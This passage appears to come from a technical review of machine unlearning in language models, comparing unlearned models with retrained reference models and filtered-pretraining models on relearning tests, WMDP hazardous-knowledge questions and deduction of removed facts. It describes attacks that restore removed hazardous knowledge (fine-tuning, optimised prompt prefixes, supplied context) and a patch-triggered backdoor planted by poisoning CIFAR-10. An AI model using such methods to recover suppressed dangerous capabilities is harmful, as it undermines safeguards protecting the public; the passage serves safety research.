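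Yang and Yeung also built a model that kept all the knowledge but gave the supposedly forgotten answers an artificially low score. It passed every output test in 12 of 45 combinations of model and seed. Their reference model can itself be unrepresentative, since repeated retraining shifted the scores of some facts by nearly one unit, but that shift is much smaller than 2.82.

### Distilling the capability away

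The slow student suggests that a developer with no reference model could remove a capability by distilling an ordinary unlearned model into a new model with random weights. The new model learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so it should not inherit knowledge that never appears in those outputs.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three removal methods, each of which used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The new students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the reference. The weakest result came from RMU, which pushes a model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction. Worse teachers seem to produce worse students, and in arithmetic RMU's teacher got 62% of the retained problems right and 6.8% of the forgotten ones. The teacher from MaxEnt, which makes the model's answers to forgotten problems as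 uncertain as possible, got 80% and 1.3%.

Knowledge that shows in the teacher's outputs can pass to the student, even through harmless text. In the LessWrong discussion *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the paper's authors gives an example. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns, and the developer deletes every sentence about the first. A teacher that knows about both may still give the first town a high probability when it reads a sentence about the second, and the student will learn from that. So deleting documents isn't enough if the teacher still has the knowledge.

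Training a new student costs about as much as retraining did in these experiments. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, then repairs the model by distillation. If θ_s holds the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N.$$

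α controls how much of the old model remains, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α and β both equal to 1 the model starts again from random weights. Distillation then continues until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has made one pass through the pretraining data.

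To score the result, Lee and colleagues compare performance P on the forgotten material after relearning:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{reference}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

A score of 0 means UNDO achieved no more than the removal method it started from, and 1 means the model resists relearning as well as the reference does. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Needing fewer labels could matter more than needing less computation, because anyone who retrains has to find the whole forget set first.

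Partial robustness also takes a lot of computation. A critic in the LessWrong discussion points out that a score of 0.5 takes about 30% of the computation of retraining, and had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. An author replies that the percentages shouldn't be treated as fixed. The small models were probably trained too briefly, the author says, which would understate the computation needed for retraining, and large developers may have faster ways to distil.

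The test on hazardous knowledge was less successful. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, and measured its answers to the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Relearning was slower than with the removal methods alone, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The damage was also hard to repair, as the scores on MMLU, the four-choice exam, show:

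| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting used for the main comparison on the small models, Gemma did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. The small language model needed about 35% of its pretraining data to recover from that much damage, which for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, and they used 300 million. This explanation is reasonable but untested, and the experiment had no reference version of Gemma. The claim that UNDO matches retraining therefore rests on the Korean and arithmetic experiments in very small models.

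### The reference model as a control

Relearning tests need a reference because any model improves when it trains on new data. In the arithmetic experiment, even the reference reached 50% under the strongest relearning attack, according to one of the authors. Anyone who saw an unlearned model reach 50% without knowing the reference's score would probably conclude that the removal had failed.

The next table gives invented accuracy figures for five models on four-choice questions about a forgotten subject, before and after the same further training on it. The original model scored 72%.

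| Model | Before | After | Gain | Gain beyond the reference | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 52% | 22 | 0 | 60% |
| A | 30% | 55% | 25 | 3 | 59% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 40 | 18 | 58% |
| C | 10% | 52% | 42 | 20 | 58% |
| D | 25% | 27% | 2 | −20 | 26% |

Model A's score rose by 25 of the 42 points that removal took away, and the reference gained 22 points from the same training, although it had nothing to recover. Only the 3-point difference could be evidence of surviving knowledge, and the training seed might explain it. Model B gained 18 points more than the reference, which is much harder to explain unless some of the original training survived.

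Model C gained the most accuracy but ended level with the reference. It started lower, perhaps because the removal method had trained it to avoid the right answers, and relearning undid that training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about gains from different starting points and recommends comparing the accuracy that models reach after relearning. Comparing gains gives the same result when the unlearned model and the reference start at the same accuracy.

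Model D resisted relearning because it was broken, as its accuracy on other subjects shows. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) warns that apparent resistance can be a sign of collapse. In its tests on WMDP with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, versions unlearned with RMU and an RMU variant gained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy during relearning. Without a reference model for Llama 3.1, we can't tell exactly how much of that gain was recovery and how much was new learning.

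When researchers can retrain a model without the target data, comparing against it changes how they interpret an unlearned model's results. On TOFU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO did, but less well than the retrained model. The retrained baseline can be high. Image classifiers retrained without a class scored between 39% and 86% on it after one of the tests in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026). In *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators recovered less than the retrained control on handwritten digits but more on faces.

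### Tests that teach the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests put new information into the model and then count what it learned as a failure to forget. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 served as a reference because it had never seen TOFU's invented authors. An unlearned model could therefore make the same gain without having remembered anything.

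Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns that the questions share. Phi-1.5 may also have got better at answering multiple-choice questions. Either way, giving a reference model the same test reveals the problem and helps estimate its size.

They raise a similar concern about prompts. In an earlier study, researchers had optimised a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Each four-choice answer takes 2 bits to record, so recording 55% of the answers takes about 1,430 bits. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle contain those answers.

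This shows only that the prefix had enough room to hold the answers. The researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to all the others. Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the test questions, optimised a prefix on that model, and gave the prefix to the version that had not been trained on those questions. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers across, but it may also have helped the model with the question format. Repeating the experiment with a prefix from a model that had never seen the answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

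The result can also depend on how the tester reads the model's answer. With one such prefix, an unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. After fine-tuning, models unlearned with NPO recovered much more when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters rather than those of the full answers. Using a reference model doesn't remove this problem, because its score may also vary with the format, so the comparison has to cover several formats.

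Feng and colleagues propose that researchers limit and report how much information a test supplies. A limit is useful even without a reference model. They cite an RMU model whose accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after removal, then rose to 62.4% after training on a handful of examples from the retain set. Those few examples couldn't have taught the model hundreds of answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

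### Testing with independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already noted that relearning speed means little without comparison to a model that never trained on the material, and that such a model is usually too expensive to train. They designed a test that doesn't need one. They split the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other, then train the unlearned model on the first group and test it on the second. If it answers correctly, the answers must have been in the weights already, because the training can't have taught them.

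Their definition of removal doesn't mention retraining either. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and U(θ) the weights after removal. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would have been no different, apart from chance, if the true answer had been different. A reference model meets this condition when nothing in the retain set gives the answer away.

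Deeb and Roger used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four sets of facts, including the years of historical events and randomly generated birthdays. They trained each unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For all three removal methods, including RMU, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same training. This is far more than guessing would achieve. If the original scores 80% on four-choice questions, a model that guesses still scores 25%, which is 31% of the original's accuracy.

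The test depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by giving the same training to a model that had never learned any of them. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. They had no such model for the historical events and the WMDP questions, so some of the recovery there could come from clues that the facts share.

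Some later methods do better on this test. When *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compared models that started from the same accuracy, its method reduced the accuracy recovered on held-out facts. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) describes a question about a birthday where only its own method kept the answer hidden, but this is a single example. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gave its unlearned model some of the forgotten facts about one topic, and the model recovered little beyond them, but another of the paper's relearning tests brought knowledge back.

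Whether a model passes a relearning test may depend on the training text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless sentences structured like the forgotten ones could restore forgotten keywords in TOFU even when sentences on the same topic did not. Deeb and Roger also warn that failing to recover the facts doesn't prove they are gone, because a model could hide each fact in a different way.

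Their test also doesn't apply to most skills. In coding, their example, it is hard to find two sets of problems where practice on one doesn't help with the other. The same is true for Korean and for multiplication, so Lee and colleagues needed a reference model to distinguish a recovered skill from a newly learned one.

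## What would a reference model for a hazardous capability be trained without?

A deletion request specifies which documents to remove, and retraining without them shows which abilities the model loses. For a hazardous capability, the developer knows which ability to remove and has to work out which documents it came from.

There may be no particular documents to leave out of training. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) orders removal targets by how hard they are to trace to training data. A single record is the easiest. General knowledge comes from many documents but is still traceable. Next comes knowledge whose danger depends on who has it, such as the details of a software vulnerability. Capabilities are the hardest, because they arise from combinations of knowledge whose parts may each be harmless. Bogen and colleagues give the example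 of a high-school chemistry course, which contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Deleting all of high-school chemistry would prevent that, but few developers would accept losing so much knowledge.

So before anyone can train a reference model, someone has to decide where the capability's data ends.

### Three candidate references

Suppose the developer of an image generator wants it to be unable to draw Mickey Mouse. The developer could train a reference without:

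- the unlicensed pictures of him (a narrow reference);
- any picture of him or of the cartoon world around him (a whole-field reference);
- anything from which a model could work out what he looks like, including mice, round ears and white gloves (a no-inference reference).

For a hazardous capability, the narrow reference is trained on everything except the texts that state the dangerous knowledge outright. Bogen and colleagues use CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, to show that such a narrow exclusion can achieve little. The pictures include people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can still draw something very like him. An unlearned model that drew him equally well would match this reference.

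Mickey Mouse was still in CommonCanvas's training set, so the model is better evidence that narrow filtering misses relevant data than that models can infer what was filtered out. A company has the same problem if it retrains a model without an artist's work to prove that the work didn't influence a picture. Bogen and colleagues point out that copies and imitations of the work may remain in the data.

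Lee and colleagues use a whole-field reference, which they define as a model trained on the original pretraining data after perfect filtering of everything "directly related" to the unwanted capability. Their forget set only has to demonstrate the capability, and need not consist of the documents that taught it. This definition works well for Korean, because a filter can recognise Korean text by its script. Few hazardous subjects have such clear boundaries, so the developer has to decide whether an immunology textbook, for example, is "directly related" to biological weapons.

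Removing a field from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model can't reconstruct it from other material. The arithmetic reference model never trained on the multiplication problems, but it did train on addition, and multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition. A more capable model might work out multiplication from that.

Only the no-inference reference rules this out, and it soon becomes absurd. In Bogen and colleagues' example, a developer who wanted to be sure that a model couldn't produce Spiderman would have to delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form.

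The choice matters because each reference sets a different target. The next table gives invented scores on two four-choice tests, where guessing gets 25%.

| Model | Hazardous subject | Related harmless subject |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 80% |
| Narrow reference | 60% | 79% |
| Whole-field reference | 38% | 62% |
| No-inference reference | 26% | 35% |
| Unlearned model | 38% | 78% |

The unlearned model scores 22 points below the narrow reference on the hazardous subject. It matches the whole-field reference on that subject but scores too high on the harmless one. It fails on both subjects when compared with the no-inference reference. Most developers would probably still rather release the unlearned model than any of the references.

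### What supports a single fact?

Even for one simple fact, the no-inference reference may not be unique. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studies facts about invented families. Suppose the fact to remove from a model is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. Anyone who can still extract that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband can deduce the removed fact, under the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's.

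Let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts that removal takes away, and R the rules of deduction. Write Ω(K∖U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts. Wu and colleagues say that a method has "deeply" unlearned a fact k if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

A removal set is minimal if removing only part of it would not be enough. The example has two minimal sets, which both contain the target fact. The first also contains the fact about Wyatt's father, and the second contains the fact about Camila's husband instead. A reference model trained without the first set can still identify Camila's husband, while one trained without the second can still identify Wyatt's father. Nothing about the target determines which of these models is the ground truth.

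In a network of 100 invented people with 400 family relationships and 48 rules, a search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half the facts. Wu and colleagues score a removal method against the minimal set it comes closest to, so they don't have to choose one in advance. When they tested four methods on four language models, removing a single fact either left much of the supporting knowledge in place or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

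A developer could avoid the choice by removing every supporting fact. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared this with two narrower approaches, using relationships from the Harry Potter novels. For example, a model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from the fact that they have the same parents. For each of 100 target facts, Wang and colleagues searched the model for chains of facts that support it. They then removed the target alone, the target and all the supporting facts, or the target and a "minimum cut", which breaks every chain they found while removing as little confidently held knowledge as possible.

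These are some of the results for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters. Each supporting chain is as strong as its weakest fact, and the forgetting score measures how far removal broke these chains, with 1 meaning completely.

| Method | Facts removed | Forgetting | Answers to nearby questions unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Gradient ascent | Target only | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
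| Gradient ascent | All supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Minimum cut | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |
| NPO with a retain set | Target only | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| NPO with a retain set | All supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| NPO with a retain set | Minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

The damage was much smaller on Qwen 3.5 (27 billion parameters), where removing all the supporting facts left 61% to 74% of the nearby answers unchanged and hardly affected reasoning. So at least part of the damage to Gemma must come from the removal methods, and a model retrained without the same facts would probably reason normally.

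The minimum cut can break only the chains that the search finds, which weakens what otherwise looks like a good compromise. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a map of relationships built from the books yielded 2,794. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, and Wang and colleagues suspect that missed chains are partly responsible. Family relationships in a series of novels are very orderly, whereas a practical skill has no list of facts and rules to search, so nobody could check that a no-inference reference for it really was one.

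### When developers find only part of the harmful data

Even when a definite set of harmful documents exists, the developer may find only some of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied this problem with data that an attacker has manipulated. Let M be all the manipulated examples and F the part the developer has identified. The share identified is

$$\alpha = \frac{|F|}{|M|}.$$

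The usual reference model is retrained on D\F, but when α is below 1, that data still contains the examples in M that are not in F. The developer wants a model trained on D\M, which requires finding those examples first.

Goel and colleagues added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 and gave all 500 the same label. The model learned a backdoor, so it gave that label to any photograph with the patch. Retraining without the poisoned photographs brought no improvement unless the developer had found at least 80% of them. At 80%, 100 poisoned photographs remain, or 0.2% of the data. Below that threshold, a removal method that matched the retrained reference model would therefore have kept the backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also describes existing methods as degrading rapidly below 80%.

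SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the examples. The unlearned model met the developer's goal better than the reference did, but it was worse on ordinary photographs, where SSD reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points on average.

The results were different when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. SSD didn't help, but retraining helped a little more each time the developer found more of the wrong labels. Goel and colleagues suggest that the backdoor depended on a few unusually important weights and that the confusion between cats and dogs depended on many, and their measurements of the weights fit this explanation. If capabilities are spread through the network, as Barez and colleagues believe, they may behave more like the mixed-up labels. The reference would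 then improve steadily as the forget set became more complete, but methods like SSD would help little when the set was incomplete.

A forget set for a hazardous capability is usually a small sample of the relevant data, like the tiny labelled sets that Lee and colleagues used. Such a sample is enough to specify what a method should remove, but a model retrained with only those examples left out would hardly differ from the original.

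### The argument against the standard

These difficulties concern which reference to train. A more basic objection is that no reference gives the right target. It has three premises:

1. The aim of safety work is that nobody can draw more than a little hazardous ability out of the model.
2. A reference model may have more than that, because it generalises from the retained data or because a user supplies the missing material in the prompt.
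3. A model may safely know less than the reference.

To see what follows, let H(θ) be the hazardous ability that a determined tester can draw out of a model with weights θ, and let h be the most that the developer will accept. An unlearned model is safe enough if

$$H(\theta_u) \le h.$$

Matching the reference, meaning that H(θ_u) is about equal to H(θ_r), is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. It guarantees safety only if H(θ_r) is below h. With the invented scores above and a limit of 40%, a model that matches the narrow reference fails at 60%, while the unlearned model passes at 38% without matching that reference.

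The first premise is close to how people in the field describe their aim. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally leave a model unable to show the unwanted behaviour even under extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a little fine-tuning. It doesn't mention retraining in this description. Lee and colleagues likewise want a model that does well on retained tasks and badly on forgotten ones, even after the strongest relearning attack.

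Bogen and colleagues point out that danger depends on the user as well as the model. An expert may be missing only one harmless detail, while a beginner could do nothing with a far longer answer, so no single value of h is right for everyone. But this doesn't help the retraining standard, because a reference model doesn't vary with the user either.

### Can a model infer what nobody told it?

The best evidence for generalisation comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which tested whether a model can learn a fact that no training document states. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, using about 5,000 statements for each code-named city. When asked which country a code-named city was in or what people eat there, the model did consistently better than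 the baseline, and it could identify City 50337 as Paris. In another task, a model that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

A filter that deleted every sentence naming the hidden city would therefore have failed. But the experiment made inference easy because the fine-tuning data contained thousands of measurements of the same hidden fact and little else. Clues to a hazardous procedure would be fewer, less direct and scattered through trillions of words. The inference was also unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures, and *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) also found that models had limited ability to make such inferences. Both papers tested models that are now old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where *Connecting the Dots* compared them, so today's much stronger models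 can probably infer more.

How far this supports the second premise depends on the reference. The worry is serious for a narrow reference and smaller for a whole-field reference. By definition, it can't arise for a no-inference reference.

### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

A no-inference reference may still gain the capability from what its user writes. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean. Its developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. A user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove the concepts of stripes and size, but the model needs them to understand zebras.

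If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a question about the forgotten subject, the user is looking for a prompt such that

$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + x) \approx M(x).$$

A model that never trained on tigers has the same weakness, so even exact unlearning doesn't remove it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and the argument is weaker the more the user has to supply. A one-line definition is enough for a tiger, but if a hazardous task required the user to paste in several textbooks, removal would already have stopped most people. On the other hand, Bogen and colleagues note that a user may have instructions without understanding them, and that a model could help by explaining the difficult parts. They add that WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't test for this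 open-ended help.

The same behaviour can be acceptable after a deletion request. Suppose a hospital retrains a model without one patient's records, and someone then enters her age and address. The model may guess her illness correctly from what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues suggest this may not be a problem if she objected only to the hospital using her records without consent. But if the purpose of the deletion was to keep her illness secret, the removal has failed, even though the model is a perfect reference.

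### Is it safe to know less?

The third premise needs only one example showing that matching the reference model is unnecessary, and the backdoor experiment comes close to providing it. SSD's model was less vulnerable than the retrained one, although it lost accuracy as a result. A clearer example would be a model that kept all its useful abilities and lost more of a dangerous one than the reference did.

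Barez and colleagues suggest that knowing less may not always make a model safer. A model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities might fail to notice them, or might introduce them into the code it writes. A model that knows nothing about poisonous mushrooms can't warn someone who is about to eat one. Barez and colleagues don't measure how often such blind spots occur.

A developer could keep some of the lost hazardous knowledge in a separate filter that users can't question directly. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter which blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise him, even if the image generator can't draw him. Such a filter would help screen prompts and answers, but it wouldn't help the main model write secure code. It also wouldn't work for a developer who publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave the filter out.

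So the premise holds as long as the missing knowledge isn't needed for something else. "Less than the reference" describes that condition too crudely, because it doesn't specify which knowledge is missing.

### Is this an objection to unlearning at all?

Yoon and colleagues could accept the whole argument and still defend the retraining standard. In their view, the argument shows that capability removal is a different problem and should have a different name. If unlearning means only removing the influence of a known forget set, then lowering the probability of certain answers is suppression, scrambling a model's internal activations is obfuscation, replacing one fact with another is editing, and teaching a model to refuse is a kind of alignment. They consider all of these useful.

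Their reason is that someone has to choose the boundaries of a hazardous capability, because the training data doesn't determine them. This is true even for a plain fact. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A deletion request doesn't require this choice because the forget set defines what to remove.

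A developer can turn a policy into a forget set by using a classifier to flag documents. Retraining without those documents is then as well defined as retraining without a patient's records. But comparing a model with the retrained one tests only whether the influence of the flagged documents is gone, not whether the classifier flagged the right ones.

The retraining standard works best for derived capabilities, the wider effects of training on F, such as mathematical skill, writing styles and backdoors, because the developer knows F and wants to find out what it contributed. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing on new tasks that use the suspected skill instead of on questions from F. Suppose the original model solves 70% of a set of new mathematical problems and the reference solves 55%. An unlearned model that refuses every question from F but still solves 70% of the new problems has kept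 the whole 15-point advantage. One that solves 30% has lost skill that came from other data. In both cases, a test on F alone could make the unlearning look completely successful.

Yoon and colleagues accept that correct unlearning may make a model worse at things its users value. A method designed to preserve a skill that came from F may be useful, but they wouldn't call it unlearning. In their view, unlearning also should not suppress a capability that the reference model has. That rule makes sense when the goal is to remove unauthorised data, but it would be reckless when the goal is to remove a weapons capability.

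Bogen and colleagues are more sceptical about what either kind of method can do. They think that many people who ask for removal really want control over outputs, and that a general-purpose model that can do "everything but X" is as unrealistic as a general-purpose computer that nobody can misuse. Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. They keep the word "unlearning" and the comparison with a reference model, but they define that model by the capability it lacks. They treat it as an example of how well a model can resist relearning. This definition fits the safety aim better than retraining without an arbitrary sample of documents, but it depends on what counts as "directly related", which their experiments with Korean and arithmetic barely test.

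### What ordinary ignorance looks like

The best reply to the argument is that a reference model can be informative even if matching it isn't the goal of removal. It shows how a model behaves when it has never been trained on a subject, so comparing against it reveals when a removal method has removed too much.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with gradient ascent on all the supporting facts got a perfect forgetting score but could no longer reason at all. An ordinary reasoning test reveals that failure without a reference model. Smaller changes are harder to judge. After NPO with the minimum cut, Gemma changed its answers to 16% of the nearby questions. A model that had never learned the removed facts might also answer many of those questions differently, or the method might have done unnecessary damage. Only a comparison with a model retrained without those facts could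 show which.

A reference model can also serve as a control for prompting tests, as it does for relearning tests. If it and the unlearned model both solve a task with the same prompt, that ability may still be dangerous, but more removal of the same kind is unlikely to prevent it.

The reply still leaves the problem of choosing a reference. A whole-field reference also lacks a good deal of harmless knowledge, so a method that destroyed the same knowledge would look precise beside it. A developer who could train both references might use the whole-field one to judge how much hazardous knowledge remains and the narrow one to judge how much of everything else remains. In the invented table, the unlearned model would do well on this test, since it scores 38% on the hazardous subject, the same as the whole-field reference, and 78% on the harmless one, against 79% for the narrow reference. The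 test fails for dual-use knowledge, where the same question belongs to both subjects and the two references answer it differently.

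## What do models trained on filtered data show?

Several groups have trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove material on a hazardous subject. These models are the closest thing to a real reference model for hazardous knowledge, especially when the researchers also train an otherwise identical model on the full data. But the forget set is whatever a word list or classifier flagged, so the claim that the model never saw the hazardous material is only roughly true.

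### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents relevant to biological weapons. They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which relate to this hazardous subject but test only knowledge that is harmless in itself.

The full filter works in two stages. First, a language model extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP, and any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. About 92% of pretraining documents were kept at this stage. A small classifier then processed the rest, and those it classified as being about the hazardous subject were removed. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

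In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used the classifier but filtered only the last 50 billion tokens. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so these models are closer to whole-field references than to narrow ones. They also repeated some documents when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

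Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format where the model never sees the options side by side, and its answer is the option it gives the highest length-adjusted probability. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and they did worse than the unfiltered model in the multiple-choice format. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

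Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text. Applied to the unfiltered model, it lowered multiple-choice scores slightly further than filtering did. Those results alone would suggest that circuit breaking removes the knowledge at least as well as never training on it.

Fine-tuning gave different results. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on up to 305 million tokens about the subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects can hardly have taught a model the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights after circuit breaking. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast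 in much smaller models, using Korean and arithmetic instead of a hazardous subject.

The protection is modest in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be harder to get than computing power. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to take more expertise to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort of building such a dataset relates to its effect.

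Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. On 1,000 new questions, each with the summary of a paper that contained the answer, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this with their tiger example. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summary, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text can also read it without a model, although Bogen and colleagues noted that not everyone who reads it will understand it.

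Training the filtered models on false documents about the subject, which was meant to strengthen the effect of filtering, often raised their WMDP scores. The proposed explanation is that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. A few points on such a test are therefore weak evidence of knowledge in either a reference model or an unlearned one.

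Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas toxic output and compliance with harmful requests don't depend on any particular fact. If so, a model trained on filtered data is a reasonable reference for removing knowledge about pathogens, but a poor one for removing compliance with harmful requests.

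### Filtering token by token

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and still misses relevant sentences in pages about something else. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute because the models they could train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show dangerous capabilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

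Token filtering uses a classifier to mark the medical tokens. In one version, the model reads these tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown. Let C_f be the computation used to train the filtered model, ℓ_f its loss on medical text (how badly it predicts that text), and C(ℓ) the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach loss ℓ. Then

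$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C(\ell_f)}.$$

For the largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with placeholders and about 30-fold with document filtering. In these training runs, data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grows with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 21 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the comparison, so the exact 7,000-fold figure seems to rest on extrapolation.

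The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its filtered models trained on virology papers, but not on cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers or code in the programming language Lisp. Cybersecurity and nuclear physics are closer to real hazards than medicine is, but the papers were ordinary research literature. Roland and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one learns more that is specific to the subject. If the trend continues, a small pair of models will understate how much more a large original model knows than its reference.

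Filtering caused a greater slowdown in Rathi and Radford's larger models, but those models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to catch up with the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model unlearned with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger, tenfold advantage for document filtering. The two studies differ in subject, model size, removal method and measure of recovery, so neither number is a general property of filtering.

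The filtered models also give some idea of how a model behaves without the target knowledge. They scored near chance on two medical exams. Their answers to health questions were usually fluent or repetitive but false, and one model called bone cysts a type of bacteria. They could still recognise that a question was medical. After training to refuse such questions, the placeholder model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did and rarely refused others. But the document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

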